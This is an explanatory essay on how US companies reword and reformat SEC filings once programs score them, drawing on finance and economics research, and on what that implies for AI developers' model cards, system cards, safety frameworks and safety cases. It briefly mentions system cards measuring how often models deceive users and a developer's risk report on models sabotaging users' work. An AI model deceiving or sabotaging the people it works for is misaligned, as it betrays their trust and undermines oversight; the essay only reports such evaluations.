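# How companies change their reports once machines read them, and what this means for AI developers' safety reports

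## Corporate filings, AI safety reports and the programs that read them

Corporate disclosure is the information that companies publish about their business, finances and risks, much of it because the law requires it. In the United States, listed companies disclose mainly through annual and quarterly reports filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. By 2016, programs made more than three quarters of the downloads of these reports, and finance researchers have found that companies write differently when they expect programs to read their reports. AI developers publish similar reports about the dangers of their models and the safeguards around them, and programs now score and compare those too.

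Suppose an industrial pump manufacturer files its annual report. Within minutes, a program at an investment fund downloads the report, counts the negative words and compares the count with last year's. A second program then sells the company's shares based on the difference, without anyone at the fund having opened the report.

The pump maker is invented, and no study seems to document a named fund doing exactly this to a named company. There is better evidence for the separate steps. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) traced the internet addresses behind the heaviest automated downloading to investment firms. Five of the top ten were quantitative hedge funds, which trade on statistical models. Cao and colleagues' September 2022 slides list Renaissance Technologies first, with 536,753 downloads, and Two Sigma second, with 515,255. The researchers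 also measured the time from each filing to the first profitable trade, judged by the price fifteen minutes later. When expected automated downloading was one standard deviation higher, that trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner according to their June 2022 draft and 10 to 15 seconds sooner according to the slides.

### What companies file, and who reads it

The annual report goes to the SEC on Form 10-K and the quarterly report on Form 10-Q. A 10-K follows a fixed order of topics, which the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* sets out for investors. Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A the most significant risks. Item 7, "management's discussion and analysis", is the company's own account of its results, and Item 8 holds the audited financial statements. The 10-Q is a shorter version, due after each of the first three quarters. (The SEC has proposed letting companies report twice a year instead;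 that was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it.)

The company writes the filing, and its chief executive and chief financial officer certify that it is accurate. The SEC decides which topics a company must cover, and its staff review filings and send comments where something looks deficient, but it does not vouch for the contents. By law, a company may not make materially false or misleading statements, or leave out material facts whose absence would make the rest misleading. Within those limits, it has a good deal of freedom over wording, order and emphasis, most of all in Item 7.

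Every filing goes into EDGAR, the SEC's Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval system. Anyone can search it for free, and it receives about 4,700 filings a day, according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. Companies also label the figures in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL, so that a program can find "revenue, 2025, US dollars" without interpreting a table.

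Investors read filings to decide what to buy and sell, and stock analysts read them to revise their earnings forecasts. *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021) cites research that linked EDGAR traffic to brokerage houses and found that analysts relied on the database for 26% of their updates. Hedge funds vary more than the pump maker's story suggests. *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?* (Crane, Crotty and Umar, 2018) tracked 557 of them through EDGAR's access logs. About two thirds opened at least one filing in a given month, but the median was four filings, and 7% of the funds used programs to collect filings in bulk. After adjustment for risk, funds that opened filings went on to earn about 1.5 percentage points a year more than funds that opened none, and the bulk collectors did not drive that result. Crane and colleagues think the typical fund already has a private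 hunch about a company and reads the filing for context.

Machine readership, meaning the share or amount of a document's reading that programs do, varies from one filing to the next, and researchers have to estimate it. Cao and colleagues treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. This method can overcount, because a downloaded file may sit unread on a server, and undercount, because a data vendor can download a file once and supply it to hundreds of clients, as Du and Tang (2025) point out in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*. The SEC also stopped publishing the download logs after June 2017, so they predate today's large language models.

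### How a program reads

A program "reads" a filing by applying a scoring rule, a procedure that turns a text into a score, a label or a decision. Human readers have scoring rules too, but seldom write them down. The three generations of machine reader in use differ in how easily a writer can work out the rule.

The oldest kind counts words. It holds a word list, for instance of negative words, and computes

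score = 100 × (negative words in the document ÷ all words in the document).

Researchers long took their list of negative words from the Harvard General Inquirer, a general psychological dictionary. It suits financial prose badly, because almost three quarters of the words it marks as negative, such as "liability", are usually neutral in a company report. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the standard. By that list, the average filing in the sample of Cao and colleagues scores 1.63, and the quarter of filings with the lowest scores fall below 1.19. In a filing of 40,000 words, those scores mean 652 and 476 negative words. An editor could move a filing of that length from the average to the edge of the least negative quarter by replacing 176 words with synonyms that are not on the list, without changing any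 figure or event.

Counting also ignores grammar. Cao and colleagues give the example "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted", which is good news, but a program with "concern" and "delay" on its list would score it as bad. People still use the method because it takes little computing and anyone can check it. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (2026), for example, uses word counts to score sentiment for the 94 companies in the Nasdaq-100 index that file 10-Ks. Item 1A made up only 10 to 15% of the length of those filings but supplied about 57% of the words left after preprocessing, the clean-up before scoring. A company that wanted to change its score could therefore start with Item 1A.

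Trained classifiers came next. The best known is BERT, a neural network Google released in 2018. It learns from a large body of text how words depend on their neighbours, so word order and context affect the result. Researchers then train it further for a particular job. FinBERT, a version trained on company filings, analysts' reports and transcripts of calls with investors, labels whole sentences as positive or negative. Cao and colleagues use the share of negative sentences as the score. Without a word list to consult, a writer can still run a draft through the same model, look at the score, revise and run it again. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor relations departments already test drafts on algorithmic systems.

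The third kind is the language-model reader, a large language model that someone uses to search, summarise or grade a document. It can use the text to answer a question in ordinary English, such as "does this company depend on one supplier?" RTÉ reported in February 2026 that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which holds stakes in around 7,200 companies, has used such models since 2025 to screen every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. That screening covers public information in general, not 10-Ks in particular. Other systems search EDGAR directly. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) records a commercial research agent that made 53 EDGAR searches in a single run.

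How well these models read depends heavily on whether they are given the right passage. Du and Tang asked six models 432 questions about figures in filings, and supplied the evidence in twelve ways. When a keyword search chose passages from the web version of the filing, the models answered 47.2% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied exactly the right passage, accuracy rose to 99.5%, and XBRL data containing the same facts added only 0.1 percentage points. The low score came from failures in searching the filing and reconstructing its tables. The questions were all numerical, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model judges tone or candour. But it suggests that a writer whose reader is a language model might gain more from choosing where to put a fact than from choosing the adjectives around it.

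A document that is hard for people to read isn't necessarily hard for machines. Du and Tang found that longer filings from 2024 tended to be somewhat more accessible to programs (a rank correlation of 0.35), because large companies write longer reports and also label their data more fully.

### The documents AI developers publish

AI developers report on safety in several related kinds of document, rather than in a standard form like the 10-K. These documents developed over several years under different names, which still overlap.

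The oldest of these reports is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document to accompany a trained model. It would state what the model is and is not for, what data its makers tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The developer writes it, mainly for people deciding whether to build the model into a product.

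A system card is a longer successor to the model card, and OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 is an early example. The developer publishes it with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. It typically covers whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, how often it deceives users and how well it resists attempts to misuse it. For a leading model, it can exceed a hundred pages. Business customers, safety researchers, journalists and government institutes rely on it because few of them could repeat the tests. Some developers still use the name "model card" for much the same kind of document.

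Both kinds of card describe an existing model, whereas a safety framework is a standing policy for future models. It lists the dangerous capabilities that the developer will test for and what the developer will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are examples. A framework consists largely of promises, so its readers are the people who might hold the company to them, including governments and the company's own staff. Changing a single verb phrase can matter a great deal, such as replacing "will pause" with "may consider pausing".

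In a risk report, a developer assesses how much risk its models pose at a given time and explains its reasoning. Anthropic published one in 2025 on the chance that a model would sabotage the work of the people using it. A safety case goes further by breaking a claim, such as "this system is safe enough to operate under these conditions", into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each, so that a critic can point to the step that fails. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long written safety cases. For an AI model, the developer writes the case, and an internal committee or a regulator relies on it when deciding whether to approve a deployment.

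Developers have more freedom in writing any of these documents than companies have in writing a 10-K. Some laws now require developers to publish some of them, but developers still choose many of the tests and nearly all of the words, and no auditor signs the result the way an accountant signs Item 8. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed narrowing that freedom with a standard report built on 100 fixed items of information. The proposal drew on the record of social media companies, whose voluntary transparency reports are hard to compare because each platform decides what to measure and how.

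### What a writer can do about a machine reader

Researchers have measured how the text of company filings changes when the reader is a program whose behavior the writer can learn. Any similar effect on AI safety documents is so far only inferred, since no study appears to show a developer rewording one because a program would read it.

Some of the changes companies make are harmless. A company may put proper headings on its tables so that a program can match each figure to its label, which makes the facts easier to find without altering them. Cao and colleagues call changes of this sort "innocuous or even welcome". Three other responses are more troubling. To illustrate them, suppose the pump maker's European sales fell by 12%.

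*Catering* means changing a text to improve its score without changing the facts it reports. The pump maker writes that European sales "came in below" last year's, because "declined" is on the word list. Luke Ellis did something close to this in speech when he was chief executive of Man Group, a hedge fund company that itself uses AI to trade. Cao and colleagues recount that he was coached to avoid words and phrases that other investors' algorithms might pick up and that could move Man Group's share price.

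*Obfuscation* means disclosing a fact in a form that makes it harder to find or understand. For example, the pump maker reports the 12% fall only in one row of a table near the end of the filing, under column headings that a program cannot match to the numbers. Obfuscation can hinder both people and programs. Cao and colleagues found that filings in convoluted language also tended to be harder for programs to parse, but clumsy drafting would produce this correlation as readily as deliberate obfuscation.

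*Withholding* means leaving out information that the writer has and is free not to disclose. For example, the pump maker stops publishing the share of pumps that customers send back, which no rule required it to publish. Securities law limits withholding in filings, because a company may not omit a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the filing misleading. The limits on voluntary reports are much weaker. Nobody outside the platforms specified what had to go in the social media reports that Bommasani and colleagues examined, so a platform could report only what made it look good.

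## Why a known scoring rule changes what people write

The pump maker has a reason to replace "declined" with "came in below" only if its staff know, or can guess, that a program counts "declined" as negative but not "came in below". Once they know, they change whatever is easiest to change. The filing now contains fewer negative words, although European sales are still down 12%. A fund that learned from old filings to associate few negative words with a good year will misread the new one.

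### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met this problem long before programs read filings. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the central banks had chosen.

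In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities start using it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the episode, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart also points out that authorities like to show they have met their targets, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

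In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas supplied a theory for the pattern Goodhart had observed but not explained. Forecasting models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the pattern in the data came from people's decisions, which a new policy would change. In his example, suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the price of its own goods. If inflation stays high, suppliers come to expect it and output returns to its trend. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy.

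The same objection applies when a fund tests a word count on ten years of old filings. Companies didn't write those filings with the word count in mind, so good test results don't show how well it will work once companies know funds trade on it. Lucas thought people's responses would be easier to forecast if policy makers announced and explained their rules than if they changed course without any pattern. By that argument, companies' responses to a published scoring rule should be easier to predict, even though publishing the rule makes it easier to game.

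### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants. "Contestant" knows the rule and can alter his application, at a cost, before Jury sees it. Jury wants to classify applicants by what they were before any alteration. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he will alter his application whenever the changes needed for acceptance cost him less than 2.

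Their opening example is school admissions. Children do better at school, on average, when their parents own many books, so a school might count the books when choosing pupils. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and any family would pay up to the price of 50 books for a place. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with more than 50 books gets in. If it sets the bar at 150, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth reaching, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But families who started with between 100 and 150 books have to buy books they don't need.

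The higher bar works because the school knows what books cost and every family pays the same price. With less regular costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) finds a similar obstacle to finding even a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve.

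Jury could instead keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues think this is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that companies have an incentive to adjust the text of their filings as long as the rule isn't completely opaque.

Some features of a text are much easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where users review places. They assumed that a spammer can freely change the number of words or capital letters, but loses revenue by deleting a phone number or web address because the advertisement then no longer works. A rule that accounted for these differences beat a standard classifier, even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers' estimates of the differences were partly wrong.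 In a 10-K, word choice is similarly easy to change, while the revenue figure is far harder.

### A model with two pump makers

A small model shows how gaming the score can put companies in the wrong order. Let *q* be the true quality of a company's year. Editing the text adds *e* points, so the score is *q* + *e*. Editing costs the company *c* × *e*²/2. The cost grows with the square of *e* because swapping in the first few synonyms takes little work, while gaining later points requires rewriting whole passages. The reader puts weight *w* on the score, so each extra point brings the company a benefit of *w*, perhaps through a higher share price.

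The writer therefore chooses *e* to make *w* × *e* − *c* × *e*²/2 as large as possible. One more point of editing brings in *w* and costs *c* × *e*, so the writer stops when the two are equal, at

*e* = *w*/*c*.

Suppose our pump maker had a year of quality 60. Its investor relations team is practised and has good software, so its *c* is 0.1. A rival had a better year, at 65, but its lawyers argue over every change of wording, so its *c* is 0.5.

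| Reader's weight *w* | Pump maker's score | Rival's score | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 65 + 2 = 67 | Pump maker |
| 0.625 | 60 + 6.25 = 66.25 | 65 + 1.25 = 66.25 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 60 + 4 = 64 | 65 + 0.8 = 65.8 | Rival |

At full weight, the worse company ranks above the better one. Below a weight of 0.625, the pump maker gains too little from editing to close the five-point gap, so the better company ranks higher again.

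The trouble arises because the companies have different values of *c*. If both had a *c* of 0.1 and the reader used full weight, they would score 70 and 75. Both scores would be inflated by ten points, but the rival would still lead by five, and a reader who knew about the inflation could subtract it. But if the score had a maximum of 70, both companies would edit their reports until they reached it, and the reader could no longer tell them apart. Checklists have a maximum like this, because a document can't earn more than full marks.

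### Muddled information

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study a more general form of this model in *Muddled Information* (2019). Each person has a "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a "gaming ability", which covers skill at manipulation, the private gain from it and willingness to cheat. In the pump example these are *q* and 1/*c*. The reader sees one number that mixes the two. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, the reader learns more from that number about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

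They also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to the existing ones. If this holds for filings, an analyst who has read 10-Ks the same way for twenty years could learn less from them once funds start trading on word counts.

A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), examines how much weight, *w*, the reader should give the score. In its numerical example, quality and gaming ability vary equally and are uncorrelated. Quality then accounts for 1/(1 + *w*²) of the variation in scores, which is half when *w* is 1.

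Suppose a reader starts by giving scores a weight of 1, because in old, ungamed data one point of score meant one point of quality. Writers respond by editing their reports to raise their scores. In the new data, a point of score predicts only half a point of quality, so the reader cuts the weight to 0.5. Writers then edit less, the scores become more reliable, and the reader raises the weight to 0.8. The next weights are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. At this "fixed point", the weight is the best one for the scores that writers produce in response to it.

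Frankel and Kartik prove that the reader can do better with a lower weight, about 0.59 in this example. Moving slightly below the fixed point of 0.68 wastes very little of the information in the scores, and the reduction in editing makes every score more reliable. By their formula, the reader's average squared error after correcting for average inflation is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴, in units where the variance of quality is 1. The error is 0.32 at the fixed point, 0.29 at the best weight, and 1 at full weight, the same as if the reader ignored the scores.

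A reader who keeps to the lower weight, with *w* at 0.59, is always tempted to raise it, because the incoming data would justify a weight of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a dominant search engine could resist, since websites respond to its rule in particular. One bank among many could not, because it would lose out to competitors that used credit scores more fully. Hedge funds reading the same 10-Ks are more like the banks. A regulator, or a single grader that everyone relies on, has more freedom to choose its weight.

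The result depends on what the reader wants to know. A fund might think that a company with a skilled communications department is probably well run in other ways. In the numerical example, once gaming ability carries more than about 38% of the weight in what the reader is trying to predict, the advice reverses and the reader should put more weight on the score than at the fixed point. The model also assumes that scores and responses are linear, and Frankel and Kartik present it as a qualitative argument, so 0.59 is not a recommended setting for a real fund.

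### Facts, tone and silence

Checkable facts have a much higher *c* in the same model. The pump maker would have to falsify its accounts and get them past its auditor to report its 12% fall in European sales as a 5% fall. If that made *c* equal to 10, the company would add only 0.1 points at full weight, and the score would be very close to the truth. An auditor can't check tone in this way because there is no correct number of negative words.

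A company can also raise its score by improving what the score measures. If funds scored pump makers on the share of pumps that customers send back, a company could make better pumps. Frankel and Kartik note that a reader who wants to encourage such effort should put more weight on the score.

But the pump maker could also stop publishing the figure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that this shouldn't help, because readers will treat silence as bad news. Suppose five pump makers have return rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each knows its own rate and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume each has the average rate, 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% gain by publishing, so they publish. The average among the silent companies is now 4%, which gives the company at 3% a reason to publish. That raises the average to 4.5%, so the company at 4% publishes too.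 Only the company at 5% is still silent, and buyers can work out its rate. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument that companies will publish their return rates because buyers treat silence as a bad sign needs strong assumptions. Buyers have to know that the company has the figure, since a company that never counted its returns would have an innocent reason for not publishing. Publishing must not hurt the company apart from its effect on buyers, as it would if competitors could learn which design keeps breaking. Companies must be unable to lie about the rate, and everyone has to agree that fewer returns are better. Buyers also have to notice that the figure is missing and draw the right conclusion.

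A program that counts words fails that last test completely, because a missing sentence contains no negative words. Leaving out bad news therefore improves the score just as rewording it would. A checklist that gives no marks for a missing item is closer to the sceptical buyer in the argument, but only for items its designer thought to include. How well a language model handles omissions depends largely on whether the person using it asks about them.

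Writers who can't make false statements can still strongly influence readers by choosing what to disclose. *Identification Design* (2025) studies researchers who must report their data accurately but can choose which results to disclose, as in evaluations of medical treatments. The reader is cautious and picks the action with the best worst case given the disclosed results. In general settings with many treatments, patient characteristics and outcomes, the paper proves that selective disclosure can lead this reader to any action the researcher prefers, even when the researcher discloses nearly everything. This cautious reader is a special case, and a reader who asked why a result was missing might be harder to steer.

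### When catering pays

Catering is likely when four conditions hold. First, the writer must be able to learn the rule, at least roughly. Loughran and McDonald's 2011 word list met this condition, and researchers can test whether companies used it by comparing filings from before and after that date. Cao and colleagues quote Loughran and McDonald's own remark that writers who know how readers use a document are likely to "avoid negative language".

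The score must also have consequences for the writer, which the model represents as *w*. If *w* is zero, the writer has no reason to edit. A share price that moves within seconds of a filing is one such consequence, but a place in a published ranking could matter too. Edits must also be easy to make, which means a low *c*. Wording is easier to change than audited figures, so catering should appear there first.

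Finally, detection has to be unlikely, or the penalty small. Suppose the editing has a 20% chance of being caught, and a company that is caught loses the benefit of three points for every point it added. The expected penalty is 0.6 per point, so the writer chooses *e* = (*w* − 0.6)/*c*. At full weight, the pump maker adds four points instead of ten, and its rival adds 0.8 instead of two. Their scores are 64 and 65.8, the same as when the reader cut the weight to 0.4, but now the reader can use the score at full weight. Replacing "declined" with "came in below" carries very little of this risk, because both versions are true and auditors don't sign off on the choice of verb.

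## What happened to US filings when programs began to read them

Cao and colleagues compared American companies' filings from 2004 to 2010 with those from 2012 to 2016 and found that "declined" was among the words whose use fell most. They examined whether companies with more machine readers format their filings differently, and whether these companies avoid words that programs count as negative. They describe the study as the first large-sample evidence of companies adapting to algorithms that assess them. It circulated from 2020, and the *Review of Financial Studies* published it in 2023.

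### Counting the machine readers

The SEC's server logs recorded requests for filings from January 2003 to June 2017, with the time and each visitor's internet address. Cao and colleagues counted the downloads of each 10-K and 10-Q in the week after it appeared, when most downloads happen. They treated an address as a machine if it requested filings from more than 50 companies in a day, and they also included any web crawler that the logs identified. The remaining downloads, presumably made mostly by people, are "other" downloads.

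By this count, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016. Their share of all downloads doubled from 39% to 78%, then reached 92% in the first half of 2017. Under a looser rule, which classifies any address with more than 50 requests in a day as a machine, almost all recent downloads would count as machine downloads. The main formatting result also held under that rule.

Cao and colleagues' September 2020 slides rank Campbell Soup, Tyson Foods, Cisco, Clorox and Western Digital, rather than the most famous companies, highest for machine downloads in 2016. Apple, Alphabet and Facebook had some of the lowest shares of downloads made by programs, probably because so many people open their filings too.

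A company has to write a filing before it can see who downloads it, so the researchers estimated each filing's expected machine readership from downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Companies could have looked up those downloads in the SEC's logs, which the SEC released every quarter after a six-month delay. The results were similar when the researchers used download figures a year older, which any company could have obtained by then.

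The study reports its results per standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity typically varies. One standard deviation in expected machine downloads is nearly a sixfold difference, from about 91 for the median filing to about 530 for a filing one standard deviation above it. The full sample contains 324,607 filings, including 81,075 annual reports. Because some data are missing, the main formatting tests use between 150,000 and 199,000 filings, and the tests of tone use about 158,500.

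### Formatting for programs

Cao and colleagues scored how easily a program can parse a filing by putting five measures from earlier accounting research on a common scale and averaging them. The average filing scores about zero. The 2005 annual report of Applebee's, a restaurant chain, scored −1.09. Its underlying code didn't mark the first table as a table, and more than ten of its exhibits were in separate files. Bank of Hawaii scored 1.37 in 2012 with a report whose code labelled every table, row and cell. The two reports would look similar to a person reading them in a web browser.

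One standard deviation more expected machine downloads went with an index score 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. All five parts of the index rose, but by very different amounts:

| Part of the index | What it measures | Rise, in standard deviations of that part |
|---|---|---|
| Self-containedness | Whether the filing holds all the information itself, without external exhibits | 0.28 |
| Standard characters | The share of characters from the basic ASCII set | 0.22 |
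| Table extraction | How easily a program can separate tables from text | 0.09 |
| Number extraction | How easily a program can pull numbers out of the text | 0.05 |
| Table format | Whether tables have headings and marked rows and cells | 0.05 |

Nearly three quarters of the rise came from keeping information inside the filing and using standard characters. Better-labelled tables, which would help a program match our pump maker's sales figures to their headings, contributed little.

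Other downloads had no such link with the index. If the link with machine downloads arose only because big, closely watched companies produce tidier filings, human downloads should have been linked to tidier filings too. Under another way of combining the index's five parts, filings with more human readers were harder for programs to parse. Cao and colleagues suggest that some formats that suit machines may be hard for people to read.

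It is harder to establish that machine readers caused companies to improve their formatting. Funds might prefer to download filings that their programs can already parse, so good formatting could also attract machine readers. But companies tend to improve their formatting in jumps, when they upgrade their software, and the researchers found that growth in a company's machine downloads predicted such a jump the following year. Formatting that a company adopted later can't have caused that earlier growth.

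For their other answer, the researchers looked up where each company's investors have their headquarters and what share of working-age people in those states hold degrees in information technology. An investment firm in a state with many such graduates can more easily hire people to build machine readers. Most of these firms chose their headquarters before AI mattered to them, and none chose it because of how the companies they invest in format their reports. A share of graduates one standard deviation higher was associated with formatting scores 0.12 standard deviations higher. The figure was smaller, at 0.04, for a more direct measure, the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that advertise AI jobs.

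Most of the improvement in formatting came before the SEC required companies to label their financial statements in XBRL, so that rule is unlikely to be the main cause. The SEC phased in the requirement between 2009 and 2011, but the average index score rose most steeply before 2008 and levelled off around 2011. The statistical tests also compare filings within the same year, which removes any change that affected all companies equally.

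### Faster trades and wider spreads

Cao and colleagues found that filings with more expected machine readers led to quicker profitable trades, and that the time saved was larger when the filing was also easy to parse. This is good evidence that their measures of machine readership and ease of parsing are valid, since a format that helps programs should matter most where programs are reading.

The speed made trading more expensive for other investors. Dealers sell a share for slightly more than they will pay for it, and the gap is called the bid-ask spread. The researchers compared spreads in the 15 minutes before and after each filing. For each standard deviation of expected machine downloads, the spread widened by a further 0.14 percentage points, about 19% of the median spread. An investor who bought $10,000 of shares and sold them again at those prices would pay $14 more.

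Dealers widen the spread because they lose money when they trade with someone who already knows what the filing contains. For the first few minutes, almost nobody knows except funds that use programs to read it. A machine-readable filing therefore helps those funds more than other investors at first, although other research has linked machine readership to less misreporting, which would benefit slower investors too.

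### Two word lists

To find out whether companies changed their wording for machines as well as their formatting, the researchers had to separate such changes from the ordinary wish to sound cheerful. They did this by comparing two lists of negative words.

The older list of negative words is the general Harvard list. The newer one is a finance list, which Loughran and McDonald compiled from 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability* (2011), along with five other lists. In the average filing, about four words per hundred are on the Harvard list, against 1.63 on the finance list.

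The newer list, the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, is public. It gives the year in which each removed word left a category, and comes with code for loading the lists into a program. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* counted around 2,300 negative words and reported that many investors' algorithms had trained on the dictionary. It also reported that the SEC eventually had to restrict machine downloads while markets were open.

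If the pump maker wants to sound more positive to people, it has reason to cut words on the Harvard list too, since any reader would find many of them gloomy. If it is writing for programs that use the newer list, it will cut the words on that list and can leave the others. A bad year should raise the count on both lists.

### Before and after 2011

Cao and colleagues compared filings from before and after the newer list appeared in print, leaving out 2011 itself. In simplified form, they estimated

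negative words per 100 = *a* × (machine downloads × after 2011) + *b* × machine downloads + other factors.

Here "machine downloads" is the logarithm of the expected number, and "after 2011" is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The other factors include the year, the company's size, profitability, sales growth and recent share returns, and either its industry or the company itself. The number *a* measures how much more wording changed after 2011 at companies with many expected machine downloads than at companies with few.

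In an invented example, programs download a pump maker's filings often and its rival's rarely. Between the two periods, listed words fall from 1.70 to 1.50 per hundred in the pump maker's filings and from 1.70 to 1.60 in the rival's. The rival's fall of 0.10 stands for whatever affected both companies, such as a better economy. The pump maker's additional fall of 0.10 is the estimated effect of machine readership.

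For the newer list, *a* was between −0.050 and −0.062. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 1.763 gives a fall of 9 to 11 basis points, or about 0.1 words per hundred, which the researchers put at roughly 5% of the average count. A filing of 40,000 words would have 36 to 44 fewer listed words, much less than the 176-word gap between an average filing and the least negative quarter.

Use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in this way. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, heavily read companies used slightly more of these words, about 20 extra in a 40,000-word filing. Cao and colleagues take this as a hint that companies were substituting words. If the pump maker replaces a word on the newer list with a synonym that only the Harvard list counts, its score on the newer list falls and its Harvard score rises.

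The timing also fits. The researchers compared the third of filings with the most machine downloads each year with the third with the fewest, tracking the difference between the two word counts in each group. This difference moved similarly in both groups until 2011, then fell faster in the heavily downloaded group. Companies in general also used fewer negative words over time, so machine readership explains only part of the decline.

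### The words that companies dropped

The researchers also looked at which words on the newer list but not the Harvard one became rarer. Measured by uses per filing, "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "declined" and "correction" fell most. "Misstatement", "late", "alleged" and "omitted" were also in the top ten. Each of the ten appeared 0.15 to 0.35 fewer times per filing. In percentage terms, "restatement" fell most, followed by "declined" and "misstatement", and the ten largest falls ranged from 10% to 35%.

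This ranking is weaker evidence than the main test because it has no comparison group. It compares all later filings with all earlier ones, so "restructuring" may have become rarer partly because fewer companies were restructuring after the recession.

The words also differ in how easily a writer can replace them. An investor learns as much from "came in below" as from "declined". But a "restatement" is a company's correction of its published accounts, and a filing that described one without using the word would be harder to search. If companies did that, they went beyond catering into obfuscation, but a reader can't tell from word counts whether a company reworded a restatement or never made one.

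Loughran and McDonald had other lists of words related to litigation ("claimant", "tort"), uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency"), strong assertion ("always", "must") and weak assertion ("possibly", "could"). They had found that investors responded less well to filings with many such words. After 2011, companies with many machine downloads also cut back on all four kinds. Use of litigation words fell by 0.19 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of machine downloads.

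The change in 2011 is less clear for some of these lists, because filings that programs read heavily already contained fewer weak and strong assertions before the list appeared in print. The loss of weak assertions could also matter to human readers, because words like "could" and "possibly" often show investors how sure a company is.

### Other explanations

The year 2011 is an imprecise starting point because Loughran and McDonald posted their paper online on 23 January 2009, so companies and funds had two years to find the list before the journal printed the paper. Few people seem to have used the list in that time. Cao and colleagues count 10 citations before 2011 and 243 by 2013. If some companies did edit their filings early, the "before" period already includes a little of the effect, and the measured change understates it.

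But the early posting does weaken one of the researchers' arguments. They treat the publication date as close to random, because finance papers take about three years to reach print and the wait varies a lot. An unrelated change in corporate writing, they reason, would be unlikely to arrive in the same year. However, companies could act on the list when they learned of it or when funds adopted it, and both happened gradually.

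The "before" period also includes the financial crisis, when companies had more bad news to report. Comparing lightly and heavily read companies addresses much of this problem, and so does the Harvard list, since a recovery should have reduced both counts. The researchers also controlled for bankruptcies, forced departures of chief executives and misstatements that led to SEC enforcement, and the estimates hardly changed. But the table for that check has no control for restructurings, even though "restructuring" tops the list of dropped words.

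Another gap is that the wording test doesn't show whether companies with many human readers also cut the listed words after 2011. It takes account of the number of human downloads, but only the formatting test used them as a placebo, and there they showed no effect. Analysts and communications advisers could read Loughran and McDonald's paper too, and an adviser might have used it as a guide to what investors dislike. Some of the editing may therefore have been for people whose ideas about tone came from the same source used in the programs.

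The effect is also smaller than "per standard deviation" suggests. Machine downloads grew so fast everywhere that the year and a company's basic characteristics, such as its size and how heavily its shares trade, explain more than 92% of their variation. The standard deviation of what remains is only about a quarter as large. If two otherwise similar companies differed by a typical amount in machine downloads in the same year, the one with more downloads would be expected to use about ten fewer listed words in a 40,000-word filing. An investor reading the filing wouldn't notice that difference, but a fund that ranks thousands of companies by small differences in their scores might.

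Download records show that a program fetched a filing, and the wording shows what the company published. The study doesn't observe anyone editing a filing, so it has to infer that companies changed their wording for machine readers. That inference is reasonable given the contrast between the two lists and the timing.

### Which companies edited most

If companies edit to influence investors, they should edit more when a higher share price is worth more to them and less when editing is risky. Cao and colleagues tested both predictions using the gap between the two word counts.

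A company about to issue shares or borrow has a reason to look good. The change after 2011 was 36% larger among the quarter of companies with the greatest need for outside finance than among the rest. The evidence for this difference is weak, since chance alone would produce one as large about 7% of the time. The same companies also showed a stronger link between machine readership and easy-to-parse formatting, and the evidence for that is much firmer.

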